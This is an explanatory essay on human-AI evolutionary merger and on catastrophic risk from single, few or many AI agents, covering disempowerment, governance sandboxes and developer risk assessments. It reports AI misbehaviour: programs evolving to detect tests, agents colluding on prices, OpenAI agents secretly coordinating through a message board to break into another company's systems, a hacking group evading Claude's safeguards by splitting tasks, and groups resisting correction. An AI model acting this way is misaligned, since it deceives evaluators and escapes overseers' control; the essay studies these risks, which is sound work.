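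However, breeders can lose control. In a 2023 essay, Rainey recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Ofria measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. Mutants soon evolved that recognised the test, paused their copying until it was over, and then spread. AI that escaped its breeders in this way might compete with people instead of merging with them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research quotes Szathmáry's warning that evolving AI could "replace or at least dominate humans".

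Rainey considers inherited AI the clearest candidate. It would require no change to human genes. A law could make everyone have an AI system and copy its contents to a new device for each child. Many parents already do part of this when they hand down a phone with their apps and accounts. Unlike an inherited hammer, which learns almost nothing from its owner, an AI could pass on what it had learned from a lifetime with a parent. Rainey suspects that inheriting the AI from only one parent would work best, just as mitochondria usually come only from the mother, which avoids harmful conflict between two sets.

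### Slow generations and easy switching

The length of human generations is a serious obstacle to humans and inherited AI evolving into one unit, because selection would be slow. Suppose half of all mothers use assistant A, half use assistant B, and every child keeps the mother's assistant for life. If mothers with A have 2.2 children on average and mothers with B have 2, A's share rises from 50% to 52.4% in one generation. After ten generations, or roughly 250 years, it reaches 72%.

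People can also switch assistants whenever they like. If half of the children in this example drop the inherited assistant and pick one of the two at random, A's share never rises above about 52.4%. Selection favours A in every generation, but switching soon cancels any further gain. Rainey's scheme therefore depends on a strong rule or habit that keeps people with the assistant they inherit. The device and its software could still change, as long as what the AI had learned about the family survived.

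*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models how the two might evolve together and finds that transitions can take several human generations. It notes that the amount of AI and people's ability to respond to it may change during that time, and that the organisations that build and deploy AI may control much of the selection. *Cognition spaces* (2026) suggests that human-AI pairs could become a new unit of selection, but only over long periods.

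Design is another problem because a company could rewrite every family's assistant overnight, which may erase the differences between families before selection can act on them. Rainey acknowledges that the boundary between evolution and design is blurred for AI. Evolution can still happen under deliberate design, as it does in dog breeding, but a pairing's traits might then reflect a company's choices more than the success of earlier pairings.

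### Firms that copy themselves

Firms could reproduce much faster than families, because they hire adults instead of raising children. They already vary and compete, but few produce offspring. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Thore Schönfeldt attributes this to the cost of training people and transferring an organisation's structure. AI agents could make both much cheaper. Rainey, who thanks Schönfeldt for ideas about businesses, describes a similar process.

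An accounting firm could have AI agents that store its procedures, training courses and decision rules. It could copy the agents to another city, where they would recruit and train local staff. The new firm would work much like the old one and, if it earned enough, would pay for copies of its own. Firms with profitable routines would leave more descendants, while those that couldn't afford a copy would leave none. If every firm made one copy a year and there were enough customers, one firm would become 1,024 in ten years, less than half a human generation.

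Copying a business would count as reproduction only if the copies succeeded or failed independently. A restaurant chain can open hundreds of similar branches, but if head office covers their losses and rewrites their manuals, the chain is one growing firm. Independently owned franchises come closer to reproduction, though most rely on a simple business that is easy to write down. AI might also make it possible to copy businesses whose knowledge is now mostly in their employees' heads.

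Such firms would meet Rainey's criterion, but their employees might not be part of the unit as cells are part of a body. A new firm inherits its AI and its routines from its parent but recruits its people from outside, much as a bean plant picks up bacteria from the soil. Employees can also have children whether or not the firm copies itself, so the firm fails West and colleagues' requirement that members be unable to reproduce outside the group. Rainey expects these firms to favour people who comply with the AI's routines, which could change how people work without making their reproduction depend on the firm. Schönfeldt describes the analysis as preliminary.

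### Whether people would be the mitochondria

The closest precedent for a merger of such different partners is the origin of the complex cell, which began when two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, merged. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion. Mitochondria still have a small genome and copy themselves inside the cell, but they have lost most of their genes and can't live alone. Rainey worries that people could likewise become essential but subordinate. He points out that, in evolutionary theory, the partner that starts a merger doesn't necessarily end up in control, so having created AI would not protect people from this.

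The comparison shows that an independent organism can become a dependent part. It doesn't show which partner would be in control, because one of the two microbes gave rise to the controlling part, and a single merger is little evidence of how unequal others would be. Rainey and Hochberg acknowledge that both microbes could already reproduce when they met, whereas people made AI. Their scenario also divides roles differently from a cell. AI coordinates memory and decisions while people provide energy, bodies and reproduction, whereas the nucleus holds most of the cell's genetic information and also controls its reproduction.

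Control over reproduction is a useful test of who is subordinate. Boudry's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* (Human Progress) uses it to distinguish domesticated animals from feral ones. By this test AI is subordinate today, because companies decide which models to copy and which to retire. AI also has some influence over human reproduction. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) points out that it already affects people's choice of partner. But a dating app that recommends a match has far less control over reproduction than a breeder who chooses which dogs may mate.

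Hochberg does not think such a merger would necessarily be threatening. He says that "many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy" but produced more complex and stable forms of life. But people may care more about what happens to the parts of the new organism than about how complex or stable it is. Rainey thinks the result would probably horrify people alive today, though people born into it might hardly know what they had lost.

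### One organism or one mind

A human-AI pairing could evolve as a unit without being an agent, as a seaweed does. Shi (2026) takes up this distinction in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a reply to Rainey and Hochberg. Shi counts a composite as a cognitive individual if its parts jointly maintain representations of events, use them for many purposes and revise them over time. A composite could have either this capacity or the ability to reproduce without having the other.

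Shi describes five levels of integration. At the first, people use AI as a tool they could remove without changing how they normally think. At the second, AI organises information for them, as a navigation system does. At the third, people and AI develop stable routines in which each responds to the other. At the fourth, a shared record of past interactions affects what both do next. They think with a common set of representations only at the fifth level, which Shi lists as "not established".

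Suppose a woman and her AI assistant keep a joint record of her travels. She corrects the record from memory, the record changes what she later remembers, and she and the assistant both use it to plan trips and settle arguments about past ones. If this continued for years, it would be evidence of the fifth level, provided she could still inspect and correct the record. It might also be blended agency, since there might be no clear answer to whether she or the assistant had made a plan. But if she only used the assistant to book flights, it would still be a tool, however heavily she relied on it.

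Researchers are still discussing what evidence would show that a transition had begun. ProSocial World's *Evolving AI* lists that question among the topics for a gathering at Harvard in October 2026. Rainey's institute also announced a workshop in Plön for November.

### Teams that break up

People and AI can also work together without forming a lasting unit. For example, engineers, mathematicians and dozens of AI agents worked on Axiom Math's project to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. When the work ended, the people could join other projects and the company could give the same models new tasks. The team left a proof and perhaps some useful methods, but it did not reproduce.

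*Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that in research to date, human–AI teams did worse on average than the better partner working alone. A reanalysis led by the institute's researchers suggests that this conclusion was too pessimistic.

If an AI does better alone than with a person, competition will favour leaving the person out over binding the two more closely. Schönfeldt argues that firms in which people and AI work together may outcompete firms staffed only by people. To last, these mixed firms would also have to outcompete firms staffed only by AI.

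## What the answer changes for catastrophic risk

AI could cause a catastrophe whether or not AI systems merge. A catastrophe here means an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends people's control over their future. The number of separate AI agents affects how a catastrophe might happen and who could prevent it.

| Outcome | A path to catastrophe | A reason for hope |
|---|---|---|
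| One agent | It has the wrong goals and nobody can stop it | People have only one agent's goals to get right |
| A few large agents | They make incompatible threats, or strike a deal that leaves people out | Each can keep the others in check |
| Many loosely linked agents | They replace people until companies and states no longer need them | The change is slow, and people can regulate how agents deal with each other |

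### One agent

If one agent came to dominate, by merger or otherwise, what happened to people would depend on its goals. Suppose it wanted to settle as many mathematical questions as possible and had no particular interest in people. It might turn farmland into data centres, and nobody would be able to stop it. Millidge argues that cooperation depends on roughly equal power, because agents can then band together against one that breaks the rules. Once one agent dominates, the others are too weak to restrain it even together.

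If the agent's goals were good, its lack of rivals would be an advantage, since the agent could prevent wars and stop anyone from building a more dangerous AI. But people might get only one attempt at choosing those goals. If AI systems formed the agent by bargaining among themselves, it would care about people only as much as those systems did.

There may be time to act before one agent takes over. Millidge points out that an agent can be more powerful than any other without being more powerful than all the others combined. For example, an agent with 30% of the world's computing power could be the strongest and still lose to those who hold the other 70%.

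### A few large agents

Powerful AI systems that work for different states could fight even if each did exactly what its owner wanted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) stresses that aligning each AI with its owner doesn't prevent conflict between owners whose interests diverge. AI could also make it easier to issue threats that nobody can take back. In the earlier example, two states dispute something worth 100, and each expects 40 from a war. If one state's AI irrevocably commits to fight unless it gets 55, the other does better to accept 45 than to fight. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first, but if both commit at once, they go to war, since they can't both get 55.

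The Soviet Union built a similar commitment into its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders could no longer give the order. Human supervision may not be enough to make such systems safe. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

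A few agents could also avoid war by dividing the world between them. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, groups of three to eight agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and their customers had no say.

Rivalry between AI systems makes AI safer only if the systems can stop each other and don't fail together. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of having dangerous goals.

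| Situation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One agent | 10% |
| Three independent agents, any of which could cause a catastrophe alone | 27% |
| Three independent agents, any two of which can stop the third | 3% |
| Three copies of one model with the same goals | 10% |

In the third case, a catastrophe requires at least two agents with dangerous goals. The second case is more realistic for threats such as a new virus, where one attacker can do enormous harm before anyone reacts.

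### Many agents

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI seeking power and without any sudden leap in ability. In its account, companies and governments serve people as well as they do because they depend on people's work as well as their votes and purchases. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments also need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

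If AI does this work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to those that don't. States will face similar pressure from their rivals. Institutions will then have less reason to give people what they want, and people will have less power to insist on it.

People might not notice at first that they are losing economic influence, because they could be getting richer. Suppose people in one country earn 60 out of a total income of 100, and AI then raises the total to 1,000, of which people receive 100. They can buy more than before, but their share has fallen from 60% to 10%, so businesses have less reason to cater to them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI systems outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford necessities.

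Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, having the state tax AI and share out the money, would leave people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. They compare this to countries that live off natural resources instead of taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. That result is not inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that are already strong may survive.

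*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, an assumption that has held so far. A better reason for hope is that people still have votes, property and jobs, and could use them to set limits early. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting what AI may own, though they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

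Evidence that AI systems won't merge is not evidence that people are safe, because large collective agents might still end up in control. Companies and states are already among the best candidates for collective agents, and their members are now people. A company could replace its workers, managers and eventually its main customers with AI while keeping its name, accounts and goals.

### Rules for a world of many agents

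Researchers who expect many AI agents have proposed ways to govern how they interact. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might emerge from a network of less general agents. One agent might find a company's filings, a second extract the figures and a third analyse them, together doing work that none could do alone. The paper calls this "patchwork AGI" and warns that people might not recognise it. Single models have become much more general since then, so a single model may reach AGI first. But the proposed defences would also apply to networks of general agents.

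There are four layers of defence: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and outside regulation. Agents would trade in a "sandbox", an economy separated from the rest of the world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes how the boundary can be sealed or permeable. If nobody designs a boundary, agents will join the human economy. A sealed sandbox is safer but less useful, because agents create most of their value by affecting the outside world, and every channel for doing so is also a possible way out.

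In the sandbox, each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt trading when activity surged. Agents would pay a deposit before taking on risky work and lose it if an overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose an agent could gain 100 by cheating, and the overseer has a 20% chance of catching it and taking back the gain. Cheating is unprofitable only if the deposit is more than 400, because the agent has an 80% chance of gaining 100 and a 20% chance of losing the deposit.

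Tomašev and colleagues think many agents might be easier to govern than one powerful mind, because regulators can observe transactions but can't reliably read a model's goals. This is a good reason to prefer many agents, provided the important coordination happens through transactions regulators can see.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should be competing or checking each other. They recommend measures such as testing agents in groups, giving each agent an identity, making agents' actions reversible, and settling who is liable for harm. Reducing one kind of failure can make another worse. Will Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), notes that training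 agents to cooperate with a team could also make them more likely to collude on a large scale.

Evans and colleagues want institutions for AI agents that work like a court, which can function whoever serves as judge. An agent's identity would matter less than whether it could fill its role. Governments would also have AI systems whose values differ from those of the systems they check. For example, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI could examine a government department's risk assessments.

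### When the checkers act as one

These institutions would fail if the auditor, the judge and the company they oversee all acted as one agent. They could also fail without a merger, if all three made the same mistakes. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents working from the same model gave their version of a project the same name. In another, similar agents congested a shared system, which received 2.4 million requests in one run but accepted only 117 jobs.

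Suppose the overseer in the deposit example runs on the same model as the agents it monitors and shares their blind spots, so its chance of catching a cheat falls from 20% to 1%. The deposit would then have to rise from 400 to 9,900. A government with separate AI systems for its courts, ministries and police could likewise have little real separation of powers if they all ran on one model.

Agents may also cooperate deliberately when developers expect them to work separately. Anderson describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents secretly coordinated through a message board during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into another company's systems. Some gave their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. The incident shows that giving agents separate tasks won't necessarily stop them from coordinating. It doesn't show that monitoring would have failed, because OpenAI had turned off its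 monitoring for the evaluation. Nor does it show that the group was itself an agent, since its members were all trying to get the answers to their tests.

Hammond and colleagues report that Drexler expects developers to be able to prevent collusion by varying agents' training and goals and limiting their communication. They found very few studies of whether safety schemes that rely on separate agents can withstand collusion. Limiting communication is probably not enough, because Anthropic's agents matched each other's prices even without a private channel. Anderson recommends always monitoring a model with a different one, ideally from a different family. This should help with shared blind spots, but different models could still learn to collude.

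Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful group of agents could take over the central system that enforces the rules and use it against people. Such institutions therefore work best if people set them up before any group of agents is strong enough to capture them.

### What developers assess

Developers' published safety assessments mostly concern single models. Developers usually release a model with a system card, which describes its abilities and safety tests. By Anderson's account in August 2026, the only multi-agent tests in these cards were some basic capability tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. The Anthropic card lists "multi-agent orchestration" as a capability, alongside software engineering and scientific reasoning, but testing how well agents work together does not show whether they are safe together.

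Anthropic also publishes longer risk reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the August 2026 report, which defines misalignment as a property of "a specific computation performed by a model in a given context". He lists its eight routes to catastrophe, which include sabotaging safety research, hiding flaws in code and escaping from the company's control. Many instances of a model could take part in any of these, but none specifically concerns a group that behaves differently from its members. Anderson calls the report generally thoughtful but thinks it underestimates failures that affect many instances at once.

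In April 2026, Anthropic assessed the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low. In its later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made Anthropic less certain. Anderson describes two such incidents, one involving OpenAI's agents and one Anthropic's, in which the agents coordinated without permission. Group behaviour may therefore already affect these ratings, though developers rarely test for it.

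METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an outside assessment, comes closer to covering groups. It examines the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and the risk that some could run without their company's permission. But such a rogue deployment could be a single agent, so assessing that risk is not the same as testing how a group behaves.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points to the resulting gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system. The sepsis experiment showed that a team can behave less safely than one agent running the same model. People can also exploit the gap, as in Anderson's account of a hacking group that got past Claude's safeguards by dividing a spying campaign into tasks that each looked harmless. Some public guidance now covers groups of agents, including the Australian Department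 of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), which explains why governing several agents differs from governing one.

### Signs to watch for

If a team kept pursuing a goal after all its members were replaced, that would be strong evidence of a collective agent. An evaluator could test this by replacing all of a team's instances with new ones whose instructions leave out the suspected goal. If the team returned to the goal, the evaluator could erase the shared notes and repeat the test. If the goal then disappeared, it was probably stored in the notes, but if it came back, it more likely came from the model's training or the task. The evidence for a collective agent would be stronger if the new instances also worked around attempts to make them drop the goal.

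The OpenAI incident shows why both tests are needed. OpenAI cleared the agents' message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. Agents mainly seem to have sought each other out when they got stuck, so each may have had its own reason to rebuild the board, even though rebuilding it looks like the pursuit of a persistent group goal.

Another sign would be a group that resists correction even though each member accepts it. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that this is possible. An evaluator could test for this by stopping some members of a team and seeing whether the others also stop, or whether they restart the stopped members and carry on. It would also be worrying if agents regularly abandoned their users' tasks for one the group had given them.

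Tomašev and colleagues recommend watching for sudden jumps in what a network can do, especially if it is also gathering resources. They also recommend watching for an "intelligence core", a stable cluster of agents that exchange a lot of information. Agents can be hard to track because they may delete, copy or replace themselves, so an evaluator may learn more by following the flow of information than individual agents. Some thresholds should stay secret, because agents could otherwise learn to remain just below them.

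Evaluators could also estimate how many independent systems are making decisions, using the "effective number" that Taagepera applied to states. If three models run 60%, 30% and 10% of the agents in an economy, the effective number is 1 ÷ (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or about 2.2, even if there are a million agents. A fall in this number would be a sign that many agents were more likely to fail in the same way, whether or not they were merging.

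Gradual disempowerment requires different measurements because it could happen without any collective AI agent. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI contributes to laws and policy. They also propose measuring how complex laws become, since people can't easily challenge rules they don't understand.
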